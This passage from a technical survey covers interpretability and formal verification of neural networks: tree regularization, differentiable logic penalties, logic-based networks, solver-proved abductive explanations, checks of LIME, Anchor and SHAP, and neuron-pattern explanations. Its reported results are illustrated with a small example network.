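| HIV: death | 0.82 (67) | 0.82 (50) | 0.76 (24) | 0.76 (62) |
| Sepsis: need for ventilation | 0.88 (94) | 0.83 (48) | 0.68 (26) | 0.85 (76) |

The speech results are the most convincing. With a medium penalty, the network ranks sounds more accurately than a tree trained directly on the data, and the tree that imitates the network has paths half as long. The HIV results are similar. For ventilation, the benefit is less clear because the directly trained tree has longer paths but a slightly better AUC than the penalized network. On all three tasks, a strong penalty makes the predictions much worse.

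Wu and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with L1 and L2 penalties. At the same short path lengths, tree regularization gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher on the sepsis and speech data, and 0.03 to 0.15 higher in predicting low immune-cell counts in HIV patients. L1 and L2 penalties simplify a network, but they don't favour boundaries that a tree can express.

These comparisons measure AUC on the network but path length on the tree. A doctor who follows the tree by hand gets the tree's answer, which may be worse than the network's.

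Wu and colleagues also showed the sepsis trees to a clinical expert. He found it sensible that the ventilation tree used four measures of breathing quality. The tree for deaths in hospital puzzled him because it rated some young patients without organ failure as high risk and some with organ failure as low risk. This led to hypotheses about factors missing from the data.

### One tree for each group of patients

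A task may be too complicated for a single small tree. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as patients with mild, medium and severe organ failure, and fitted a separate tree to each. The penalty acts on the regions whose trees have the longest paths. Penalizing the sum over all regions worked less well, because training could lower the sum by giving every input in an easy region the same class.

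On an artificial task with five regions and few, noisy training examples, accuracy was 83% without a penalty, 85% with a single tree and 93% with regional trees. The average path lengths were 17.9, 6.3 and 8.2 respectively. However, the regional version was much harder to train. The estimators often mispredicted the path length, and repeated runs gave different networks, until the researchers pruned the trees, fixed the random choices in fitting them, lowered the learning rate and gave the estimators more examples.

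A physician who examined the regional sepsis trees recognised his own categories of patients in them and asked for changes, such as moving the question about oxygen higher up the tree. This feedback is useful, but it came from individual experts judging whether the trees made medical sense, and it does not show that the experts could predict the network's decisions.

### Turning a logical rule into a penalty

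A tree penalty controls the length of the explanation, but the data determine its content. Sometimes developers want the network to obey a specific rule. A rule is either true or false for a given input, so it again provides no gradient. Developers therefore need a number that measures how badly the network breaks the rule.

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a system that makes this translation automatically. A comparison costs nothing if it holds and otherwise costs the amount by which it fails. For example, "x1 + x2 ≤ 0", which is the condition for N12 to be off in the example network, becomes max(0, x1 + x2). This penalty is 0 at (1, −1) and 1 at (1, 0). Larger rules combine such penalties:

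| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | penalty of A × penalty of B |
| if A, then B | penalty of "not A" × penalty of B |

The sum is zero only if both penalties are zero, and the product is zero if at least one is. So the whole penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds. DL2 has no separate translation for "if A, then B" and rewrites it as "not A, or B", as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains.

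For example, the rule "if x2 < 0, then y1 ≥ y2" has the penalty max(0, −x2) · max(0, y2 − y1). If a partly trained network gives the scores y1 = 0.2 and y2 = 0.6 at the input (1, −0.5), the penalty is 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. Training can reduce it by adjusting the weights until y1 reaches y2.

How a rule is translated into a penalty affects whether training makes progress. Fischer and colleagues compare their translation, DL2, with an earlier one from probabilistic soft logic, using the rule that two numbers between 0 and 1 must both equal 1. The earlier penalty is max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0), which is flat at (0.2, 0.2), so the search stops there even though the rule does not hold. DL2's penalty is |x1 − 1| + |x2 − 1|, and following its gradient downhill from the same point leads towards (1, 1).

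A rule should also hold on inputs outside the training set, so DL2 alternates between two steps. It first searches a permitted range, such as all images close to a training image, for an input on which the network breaks the rule. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on that input. For example, Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to impose the rule that an image classifier should be almost certain either that a picture shows a person or that it doesn't. The classifier has no "person" class, so the rule adds up the probabilities for "baby", "boy", "woman" and similar classes.

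The same translation can be used to search for inputs while the weights stay fixed. One example in the paper is a search for an image that the network classifies as a deer while a particular hidden neuron outputs zero. Fischer and colleagues report that many such searches take seconds, even on large image networks. If the penalty reaches zero, the search has found an input that meets the conditions. If time runs out first, such an input may still exist, whereas a solver could prove that none exists. For the same reason, a network trained with DL2 may still break the rule on inputs that the search missed.

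Other systems translate "and", "or" and "not" differently, and the differences are hard to compare. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common language for defining these translations, proving their properties and testing them. One such property is whether equivalent rules get equal penalties. In DL2 they may not, because "A and A" means the same as "A" but gets twice the penalty.

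### Imposing a rule and rewarding a short one

DL2 and the gradient penalty require a person to know something about the right answer, and they reward the network for matching that knowledge. The imposed rule explains only the decisions it covers. A network could satisfy "if x2 < 0, then class 1" on every input and still have a very complicated boundary where x2 is positive.

Tree regularization doesn't require anyone to know the rule beforehand. The program extracts a tree from the network during training and penalizes long trees. The resulting tree can reveal something new, such as the strange pattern in the sepsis deaths, but a short tree can also be medically wrong. Developers who want explanations that are both short and sensible can combine the penalties, though they then have more settings to tune.

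### Networks that translate into formulas

Another approach is to choose the network's structure so that a program can write the network's decisions as a logical formula. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) introduced a family of such networks. Their inputs are concepts that people understand, such as whether an image contains a nose or lips, and each concept has a value between 0 and 1. If the raw data are pixels, an ordinary network has to detect the concepts first.

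To obtain a formula, the program rounds each concept to true or false and builds a truth table, which lists combinations of concepts and the network's decision for each. Every row with a positive decision gives one formula. For example, if the network recognises a human in an image with a nose and lips but no feet, the row gives "nose and lips and not feet". Joining these formulas with "or" gives a formula for the class. With 20 concepts, a complete table would have about a million rows, so the program uses only the combinations that occur in the data. To keep the formulas short, methods in this family limit the number of concepts in several ways, such as adding an L1 penalty or removing the weakest connections.

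*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version that learns which concepts matter for each class. It ranks the formulas of individual examples by support (the number of examples each formula fits) and adds them to the class formula one at a time until the class formula stops getting more accurate on separate validation data. Leaving out rare cases keeps the class formula short, but it can then miss inputs that the network puts in the class.

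Rounding is another source of error. A network's output may differ between concept values of 0.6 and 0.9, but the truth table counts both as true. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* that formulas built afterwards from truth tables are therefore not guaranteed to match the network. They also note that one variant, which uses ReLU neurons and removes concepts only when extracting the formula, predicts better but produces formulas that match the network less closely.

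TELL is a single layer whose logical formula can be read from its weights. For each class, it computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid, x contains yes/no features and no weight is negative. The prediction is positive when w·x + b is above zero. Since no weight is negative, making another feature true can never lower this sum. If the weights of a set of true features add up to more than −b, those features are therefore sufficient for the class, whatever the other features are. The minimal sufficient sets together give the complete rule.

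An article on the research website AIhub, *TELL* (2025), works through an example with the weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The first feature is enough by itself, because 5 is greater than 2.5. The second and third are enough only together, because each weight is less than 2.5 but their sum is 4. The resulting rule, "x1, or both x2 and x3", matches the layer's decision on all eight possible inputs.

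This is almost the same search that Craven described for single neurons in 1996. TELL avoids negative weights by adding a reversed copy of each feature, 1 − x, so that a rule can include "not x". The main difference is that TELL has only one layer between the features and the decision, so its rules don't lose accuracy by passing from one rounded neuron to the next, as the rules of the 1990s did.

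The exact match has drawbacks. A single layer draws one flat boundary, so it cannot represent "exactly one of x1 and x2 is true", however long it trains. An exact rule can also be far too long to read. With 20 features of weight 1 and a bias of −9.5, any 10 true features are sufficient, which gives 184,756 minimal sets. The M-of-N form from the 1990s would express this in one line, as "at least 10 of the 20". Ragno and colleagues use an L1 penalty to push unnecessary weights towards zero, and the search sorts the weights and skips sets that are already sufficient. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, but they found it fast enough in practice.

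In experiments, TELL classified about as accurately as existing methods, and its formulas agreed with the model's output more often. For numerical data, an extra step learns thresholds that turn measurements into yes/no features. For images of birds, TELL works on concepts or typical image patches that another network has detected. The formula explains how these lead to the species, but not how the other network detected them from pixels. Ragno (2025), in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks that process graphs, such as molecules in drug discovery, both by imitating an existing network and by building a new kind of layer.

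More complicated rules need more layers, which can also be made of logical operations. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) describes networks in which each neuron takes two inputs and performs an operation such as "and" or "or". Training uses smooth versions of these operations, which provide gradients, to learn which operation each neuron should perform. Afterwards, every neuron keeps one exact operation, and the network chooses a class by counting how many of each class's rules apply. The finished network is a logical formula, so it needs no separate explanation that could be wrong, but a formula with hundreds of operations is no easier to read than a list of weights.

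These networks are difficult to train because the gradients weaken with every layer. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) uses an ordinary trained network as a teacher for the logic network, and limits each neuron's choice to eight operations and eight connections to simplify training. Only the training objective changes, so the result is still pure logic. The logic network explains its own decisions exactly, but explains its teacher's only by imitating them, like the trees of Wu and colleagues.

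### Experiments on whether people can use the rules

All this work assumes that people understand short rules better than long ones, and logical formulas better than weights. The AIhub article justifies using logic on the grounds that people learn to reason with logical statements from an early age. Wu and colleagues considered a path of up to 25 questions short enough to follow by hand. Experiments with people support the preference for short rules more strongly than the preference for logic itself.

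Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules themselves. Participants saw a decision set, a list of cases that each connect some conditions to an outcome, and had to apply it to a given situation. The topics were invented so that prior knowledge would not help. In one, an alien's meal depended on things like the weather and its food preferences, and in another, participants judged whether a drug was suitable. Six experiments changed three properties of the rules:

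- the number of lines and terms
- whether the rules defined new concepts, such as "windy weather", and used them in later lines
- how often the same terms appeared again

An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that almost every increase in complexity made people slower. Extra lines and new concepts had a much larger effect than repeated terms. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, summarises the overall finding that longer explanations led to lower accuracy, slower answers and lower ratings.

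These results support shortening rules, but they also suggest that length is an incomplete measure. Defining a new concept can replace several long lines with short ones, but readers then have to learn the concept. Average path length does not measure the effort this takes, or the difference between a question about blood pressure and one about an obscure feature of a sound recording. The participants also only had to apply rules they could take as given, whereas someone examining a neural network has to judge whether the rules are acceptable.

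In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested that kind of judgement with 62 people. Participants saw sets of constraints meant to control an agent in a grid-based game of capture the flag, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. They had to decide whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. Only some participants knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

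The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, whereas tossing a coin would give about 50% on yes/no questions. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both made a significant difference. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. Siu and colleagues concluded that their data do not support the belief that formal specifications are inherently easy for people to interpret.

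Conditions over time are harder to read than the conditions in a small decision tree, so the 45% figure doesn't estimate how well doctors would read the sepsis trees. The tendency to approve is more relevant, because if people readily accept a wrong specification, an expert's approval of a few trees is weak evidence that the trees are right. A better test would give people a tree and new patients, and count how often they correctly predict what the network will do. Even someone who read the tree perfectly would get some predictions wrong if the tree were wrong about the network.

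### When the tree and the network disagree

Wu and colleagues measured how often the imitating tree and the penalized network made the same prediction on test examples. The two agreed on 81% to 93% of examples in the medical tasks and 85% in the speech task. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, the outcome whose tree had puzzled the clinician. These figures come from networks with 50 units, and the tree he saw imitated one with 100, so its agreement may have been different. But if it was similar, the strange pattern may have come from the tree rather than the network.

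Regional trees did not solve the problem, as their agreement with the network ranged from 88% to 91% across six datasets. In their 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that if they required 95% agreement, a tree small enough to follow by hand might not exist. They also argued that perfect agreement would be undesirable, because a network that behaves exactly like a small tree has no advantage over the tree. They hoped the network would depart from the tree on difficult examples, where it could use its greater flexibility. This makes sense for accuracy, but difficult cases are often the ones people want explained.

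As with TREPAN's trees, a person cannot tell from an overall percentage whether the tree agrees with the network on their own case. The one-question tree for the example network, "class 1 if x2 < 0, otherwise class 2", agrees with the network on 83% of the box. It is always right when x2 < 0, as proved earlier, but wrong for one in three of the other inputs. The tree presents both answers in the same way, although only the first is guaranteed. A solver can tell the branches apart with one query each, by proving that the first is always right and returning a counterexample such as (1, 0.1) for the second.

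## 2017 to 2019: proving which input features are enough for a decision

New solvers in 2017 could analyze a ReLU network as a whole, which removed the main weakness of Thrun's interval analysis. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva then used such solvers to prove which input features are enough for a decision. Their proofs also gave researchers a standard for judging popular explanation tools that offer no guarantee.

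### Solvers for whole networks

Katz and colleagues report that before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to postpone splitting neurons into on and off cases. It gives each neuron one variable for its sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output not to match the sum.

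Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 for which the output is at least 0.5. Reluplex first sets the output to 0.5, which forces one neuron to output 0.5 although its sum is still 0. It then raises the sum to 0.5 and adjusts the input to match, which solves the task without splitting any neuron.

Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the range of other neurons, and splitting about 10% of them often settled the rest. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple queries about the aircraft networks. Gurobi, a general optimisation program, solved three of them and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. Harder properties took Reluplex longer. One proof took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and Reluplex ran out of time on four of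 the 45 networks. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

The alternative was mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with switches that are either 0 or 1. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, gave each neuron a switch z of the kind described in the first section. An optimisation program can turn the switch into two linear constraints:

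output ≤ M⁺ · (1 − z) and s ≤ M⁻ · z

Here, s is the amount by which the neuron's sum falls below zero, and the sum must lie between −M⁻ and M⁺. Tighter limits make the search faster, so Fischetti and Jo computed limits for every neuron before starting the main search. For a network with 70 hidden neurons that read handwritten digits, this raised the share of problems solved within five minutes from 7% to 67%. Networks with 100 to 200 hidden neurons still took an hour or more.

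A neuron needs no switch if the limits show that it is always on or always off for the inputs the query allows. In the example network, fixing x2 at −1 keeps N11 on and N12 off, which also determines the states of N21 and N22, so there is nothing left to search. If x1 is fixed at 1 instead, N21 and N22 can each be on or off, so both need switches.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this effect on networks with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. They mostly examined small changes, such as moving each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over such a small range of inputs, most neurons are either always on or always off. When they computed each neuron's limits over all possible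 images, the average time on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. This matters for explanations because a feature that an explanation leaves out may take any value in its range.

### Abductive explanations and the deletion loop

Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. In the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, the observation is the network's decision, and the hypotheses are the feature values of the input. Suppose a network κ assigns class c to the input v = (v₁, …, vₙ). A set of features X is sufficient for this decision if

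for every permitted input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A set of input features X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient for the decision and minimal, meaning that it would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. In logic, this corresponds to a prime implicant.

A simple loop finds such a set:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Free one feature, and ask the solver for an input that matches all the fixed features but gets a different class.
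3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

At (1, −1), the loop starts with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 fixed. It frees x1, and the solver proves that every x1 from 0 to 1 gives class 1, so x1 stays free. The loop then frees x2 too, and the solver finds a counterexample such as (1, 1), which gets class 2. The loop therefore fixes x2 again and returns {x2 = −1}. Testing x2 first gives the same result, because fixing only x1 = 1 still allows (1, 1).

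The loop needs only one pass, because if freeing a feature allows a counterexample, that counterexample remains possible however many other features the loop frees later. The order in which it tests features matters when a decision has several explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 1 if at least one of them is positive. At (3, 2), either number is sufficient on its own, so the loop drops whichever it tests first.

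### Finding a smallest explanation

The loop can therefore return a long explanation when a shorter one exists. To find a smallest one, Ignatiev and colleagues start with no features fixed and use counterexamples to choose which to fix. A correct explanation must fix at least one of the features in which each counterexample differs from the original input, since otherwise the counterexample would satisfy it. The program repeatedly chooses a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set of features that includes at least one of these differences for every counterexample found so far, and checks whether fixing those features guarantees the decision.

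For (1, −1), the search could go as follows:

| Features fixed | Solver's answer | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5) gets class 2 | fix x1 or x2 |
| x1 = 1 | (1, 1) gets class 2 | fix x2 |
| x2 = −1 | no counterexample | finished |

The first set that passes is a smallest explanation, because every correct explanation must include at least one feature from each set of differences, and the program always tries a smallest set that does. This search can take much longer than the loop because it can need many rounds.

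### Explanation sizes on small networks

The hepatitis records in the first section come from one of twelve datasets, each with 9 to 32 features. Each network had 10, 15 or 20 hidden neurons and was at least 92% accurate. The table shows per-record averages for six of the other datasets, obtained with a mixed-integer solver.

| Dataset (features) | Minimal: features | Minimal: seconds | Smallest: features | Smallest: seconds |
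|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes (16) | 4.6 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 5.2 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| Heart disease, "heart-statlog" (13) | 8.1 | 0.15 | 7.1 | 1.01 |
| Heart disease, "cleve" (13) | 8.6 | 0.32 | 7.9 | 5.14 |
| Glass (9) | 7.8 | 0.15 | 7.7 | 0.29 |
| Backache (32) | 19.3 | 0.85 | not finished | not finished |

Across all twelve datasets, minimal explanations contained an average of 60.5% of the features, which Ignatiev and colleagues considered a reasonable reduction. The size of the explanations varied a lot. For some credit applicants, one of 14 features was enough, but on nine datasets, at least one record's explanation included every feature, so it applied only to that record.

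Images were much harder, even though the networks had just 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Finding a minimal explanation took an average of 53 seconds, and the explanation contained about 500 of the 784 pixels (64%). The search for a smallest explanation did not finish for any image within an hour.

The order in which pixels were tested strongly affected which ones remained. When the loop started at the top left, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote that this result was logically correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the image belonged to its class. They found the explanations more sensible when the loop started far from the centre or with the dark pixels. Even then, the pixels kept for a 1 did not follow its shape. Many 3s contain the shape of a 1, so the explanation also has to include pixels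 that would be part of a 3 but not of a 1.

These explanations are long partly because they must hold for every combination of values in the free pixels. Most of these combinations look like noise, but a user may only care about images of digits that someone could have written.

### Compiling a classifier into a logical circuit

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) produced the same kind of explanation by first compiling the whole classifier into a decision diagram. Their classifiers compute the probability of a class from yes/no features. A decision diagram is a graph of questions that always come in the same order. Different paths can lead to the same later question, which keeps the graph smaller than a tree.

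Once the diagram exists, the program can find the prime implicants without calling a solver. At the first question, it looks for explanations that don't mention the feature it tests, which must guarantee the decision on both branches. It then looks for explanations that need the feature, using only the branch the input follows. It repeats these steps down the graph. On datasets with 15 to 22 features, this took about 0.02 seconds per input.

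One of their examples is a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. A student with all four gets in, and this decision has three explanations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first-time applicant and exam
- first-time applicant, exam and good grades

A list like this is more informative than a single explanation, which could make the student think the exam played no part. But the list can be long. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts a Congress member's party from 16 votes, and the resulting diagram had 630 nodes. The decision for one Republican had 30 explanations, and the shortest used nine votes.

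Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same voting data and found explanations of three to five votes for the same person. They called this result impressive and suggested that neural networks might generalise better. However, both methods look for prime implicants, so the difference in length comes from the classifiers and is not evidence that either method is better. A classifier that ignores relevant votes can also have short explanations.

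Compilation is the step that takes the most computation. Shih and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for the simplest classifiers of this type, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. The solver approach does not build a description of the entire classifier, but it needs new solver calls for every explanation.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from a correctly classified one but gets the wrong class. The search for a smallest explanation suggests a connection between adversarial examples and explanations, since it uses changed inputs that get a different class. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that can be changed to alter the decision while all other features stay fixed. It states that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of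 the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

For the admitted student, losing any one of the four features would not lead to a rejection. Losing any two would, except for "first-time applicant and exam", because work experience and good grades would still be enough. The other five pairs are therefore the minimal contrastive explanations, and each of the three abductive explanations above contains at least one feature from each of these pairs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this relationship also means both kinds of explanation involve the same features overall.

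In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a related result for whole classes in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They define an explanation of a class as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different class. Every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature, because otherwise some input would satisfy both and have two classes. In the example network, x2 = −1 guarantees class 1 and x2 = 1 guarantees class 2, so the two conflict on x2.

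A counterexample may be far from a given input, so to obtain an adversarial example, the program chooses the counterexample nearest to the input and copies any values it doesn't set from the input. Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated this on images of a 5 and a 6, with every pixel either black or white and only a small patch allowed to change. The patch on the 5 had 20 pixels. Fixing any one of them was enough to keep the decision, so the only counterexample changed all 20, and the resulting image was classified as a 6. The test confirms the theorem on a real network, but the patches were too small to show much about whether the method is practical.

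Later work connected the two ideas more closely by limiting how far the free features may move. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out adversarial examples within a perturbation radius ε. The limit also makes the solver's task easier, for the reason Tjeng and colleagues identified, and VeriX and other later methods use it on larger networks.

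### Checking LIME, Anchor and SHAP

A solver can also check explanations from other tools. LIME creates variations of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula whose weights rank the features. Its successor, Anchor, returns a rule, and inputs that satisfy the rule should get the same decision with high probability. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked whether these explanations hold for every possible input. They tested explanations of boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, because boosted trees are easier for a solver to analyze than neural networks.

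In one example, a model sorts animals into classes. For a pit viper, Anchor returns the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. To repair the rule, the program runs the deletion loop, testing the features outside the rule first so that it tends to keep those inside. The proved explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

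On five datasets about income, loans and crime, most explanations failed the check:

| Dataset (features) | LIME: incorrect | Anchor: incorrect | Anchor: average length | Proved minimal: average length | Proved smallest: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
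| COMPAS, reoffending (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Much of Anchor's result comes from the length of its rules. On the German credit data, even the smallest correct explanations were almost three times as long as Anchor's, so most of its rules were too short to guarantee the decision. LIME failed for a different reason. It requires the number of features to be set in advance, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the length of a proved explanation. A correct set of that size therefore existed, but LIME usually picked other features. An extended version of the test added SHAP, whose explanations were incorrect for 71% of the adult income records, 17% of the loans and 86% of the recidivism records.

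This standard is stricter than Anchor's. A single counterexample makes a rule incorrect, whereas an Anchor rule only needs high precision, meaning that most inputs that fit the rule get the same class. For the example network, the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 71% for class 1 if x2 is spread evenly over its range, because inputs that fit the rule get class 1 whenever x2 is below 3/7.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore tested whether Anchor's rules are as accurate as promised. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden outputs are all −1 or 1, with about 25 neurons per layer. A program estimated how many possible inputs fit each rule and how many of those get the predicted class. The rules were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others, so demanding a perfect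 guarantee is not the only reason for the poor results.

Many counterexamples also describe impossible inputs, such as a person recorded as both a husband and female in data where this never occurs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excludes such combinations using rules learned from the data. With these exclusions, SHAP did best, usually giving correct explanations in more than 80% of cases, compared with more than 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. Most of the correct explanations still contained unnecessary features. The checks therefore show that these tools don't provide guarantees, but the failure rates in the table overstate how often a user would meet a realistic exception.

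### What the early proofs left out

Ignatiev and colleagues explained tiny networks, although verifiers could already handle far larger ones. Those verifiers were fast when inputs could change only slightly, but an abductive explanation lets the free features take any value. Explaining a decision about a 784-pixel image also takes 784 solver calls. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of faster solvers, but their loop needed one that could add and remove constraints between calls without restarting. Later researchers proved how hard the task is in general and found ways to speed up the loop.

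Fixing exact values also limits how many inputs an explanation covers. At (1, −1), the only abductive explanation is {x2 = −1}, although the wider condition x2 < 0 gives the same guarantee. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces single values with sets of values, and methods from 2025 and 2026 compute intervals and other shapes.

These explanations also leave out the hidden neurons. The solver's constraints include the state of every neuron, but the deletion loop removes only conditions on the inputs and discards the solver's other results. At (1, −1), one discarded result is the pattern "N11 on and N12 off", which guarantees class 1 for far more inputs than x2 = −1 does.

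## 2019 to 2025: on/off patterns of hidden neurons as proved conditions

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used such patterns themselves as explanations. They compare a ReLU network to a program with many if-statements. Each input follows one path through a program, and software engineers describe that path by the conditions that lead down it. In a network, the neurons' on/off states serve as these conditions, because all inputs with the same states go through the same arithmetic. Their method, which later became the tool Prophecy, finds patterns that seem to guarantee that the network predicts a particular class, then uses a verifier to prove that they do.

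### Input properties and layer properties

An input property is a pattern that guarantees the decision and fixes the on/off state of every neuron that feeds into the ones it includes. A layer property fixes neurons in only one hidden layer.

The inputs that satisfy an input property always form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. As in a network whose neurons are all fixed, this follows from linearity. The pattern fixes the state of every neuron that feeds into a neuron it mentions, so the sum of each mentioned neuron is a linear formula of the inputs, and the neuron's state adds one linear inequality. Each inequality cuts the region along a flat surface, which leaves it convex.

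The argument fails for a pattern that doesn't fix the states of earlier neurons, because the formula for a neuron's sum then depends on which of them are on. Suppose x1 in the example network could go down to −1. Then (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) both satisfy the pattern "N22 off". At their midpoint, (0, 0.5), N11 is 0 and N12 is 0.5, so N22 receives 0.05 and is on. The region for "N22 off" is a union of convex pieces, one for each combination of states in the first layer.

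Layer properties tend to cover more inputs because they combine many pieces. Gopinath and colleagues expected them to group inputs that the network processes similarly, even if the inputs look different. They also warned against choosing a layer too close to the output, where a pattern may cover everything the network assigns to the class without showing how the network reached that decision.

### Dropping neurons from one input's pattern

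The first of their two algorithms finds an input property for a given input. It resembles the deletion loop of Ignatiev and colleagues, but it frees neurons instead of input features:

1. Run the network on the input and record the state of every hidden neuron.
2. Ask the verifier whether these states guarantee the decision. If they don't, add the decision itself as a condition, which is also linear in this region, and stop.
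3. Free the whole last hidden layer and check again. If the guarantee still holds, free the layer before it, and continue until the guarantee fails.
4. Restore the layer that caused the failure, and try to free its neurons one at a time.

At (1, −1), the recorded pattern is "N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off". The algorithm can free the second layer, because with N12 off, N21 receives 0.5·N11 and N22 receives −0.5·N11. As long as N11 is on, N21 must be on and N22 off. Freeing the first layer too would leave no conditions at all, so the algorithm restores it. It then has to keep both neurons, because dropping either one admits a tie. The result is "N11 on and N12 off", or in terms of the inputs

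x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Its area is 0.5, and the whole box has area 2.

Starting from (1, 0) gives another explanation of class 1. Both first-layer neurons are on at this input, but that alone does not guarantee the class, so the algorithm keeps N21 and returns "N11 on, N12 on, N21 on". The region for this pattern, −x1 < x2 < (3/7)·x1, has an area of 0.71. The layer property "N21 on" covers both regions with a single condition, but the algorithm cannot return it because it considers only patterns that also fix all the neurons feeding into N21.

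Gopinath and colleagues show that the number of verifier calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer. Each call can still take a long time, so they also develop a method that relies mostly on data.

### Learning patterns with a decision tree

The second algorithm looks for layer properties and calls the verifier only at the end:

1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record the predicted class and the states of the neurons in a chosen layer.
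2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from these states, with questions such as "is N11 on?".
3. Turn each path through the tree into a pattern, but only if all the inputs that follow the path have the same class.
4. Sort the patterns by support and ask the verifier to prove them.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to the example network, one of which lies outside the box:

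| Input | N11 | N12 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 2 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 |

In the paper's illustration, the tree gives the pattern "N11 on and N12 off" for class 1. A tree that tested N12 first would stop after one split, because both inputs with N12 off belong to class 1, giving the pattern "N12 off". This pattern fits the data perfectly, but a verifier that counts ties as failures would reject it because the input (0, 0) produces a tie.

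The algorithm then tries to repair the pattern by adding every other neuron in the layer that has the same state for all supporting inputs. Here, it would add "N11 on", and the proof would succeed. This step never lowers the support on the known inputs, since the supporting inputs already meet the added conditions. If the proof still fails, the algorithm fixes the entire layer to the states of one supporting input, which may exclude most of the others. If that fails too, it discards the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding counterexamples to the data and growing a new tree, but this could require too many verifier calls.

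### The collision-avoidance study

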